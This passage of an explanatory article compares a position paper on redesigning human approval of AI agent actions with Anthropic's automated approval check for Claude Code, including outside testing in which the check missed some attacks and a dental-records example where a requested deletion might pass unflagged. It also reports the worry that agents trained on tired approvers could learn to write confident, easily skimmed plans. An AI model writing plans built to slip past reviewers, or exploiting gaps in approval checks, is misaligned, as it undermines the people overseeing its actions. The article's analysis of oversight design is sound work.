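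Mitchell and colleagues agree that current approval systems wear people out, but they want companies to redesign agents around human attention. They would reserve approvals for decisions that need judgement, let people review related actions together, and have approvers regularly do the underlying work without AI so they keep the skill to judge it. They draw on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. They also warn that training agents on tired people's approvals could teach the agents to write confident plans that are easy to skim.

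They accept automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgement, and partly agree that better tools will help. They also admit that users may dislike designs that reduce overreliance, and that monitoring approvers is a form of workplace surveillance. Their paper is a position paper, so it includes no test of whether the measures would work together.

Anthropic's improved check still missed 7% of the synthetic attacks in an outside security test, though the testers had designed those attacks to defeat it. The company says that auto mode does not eliminate risk and advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, if the agent can't make progress.

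The two sides therefore agree that people should see fewer routine prompts and still decide some serious cases. They differ mainly over how much support people need to decide those cases well. Bainbridge's point applies to Anthropic's fallback, since someone who has approved nothing for hours may suddenly have to judge an action that the automated check has refused. Anthropic has published no evidence on how well users judge these actions, or how well they review high-stakes changes when they follow its advice to do so.

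The dental plan would be a hard case for either kind of review. The manager asked for a tidy database, and the plan openly includes deleting old records, so an automated check might treat the deletion as a requested action and not flag it. The check would have no more information about the paper files than the manager did, so someone would still have to ask the branch.
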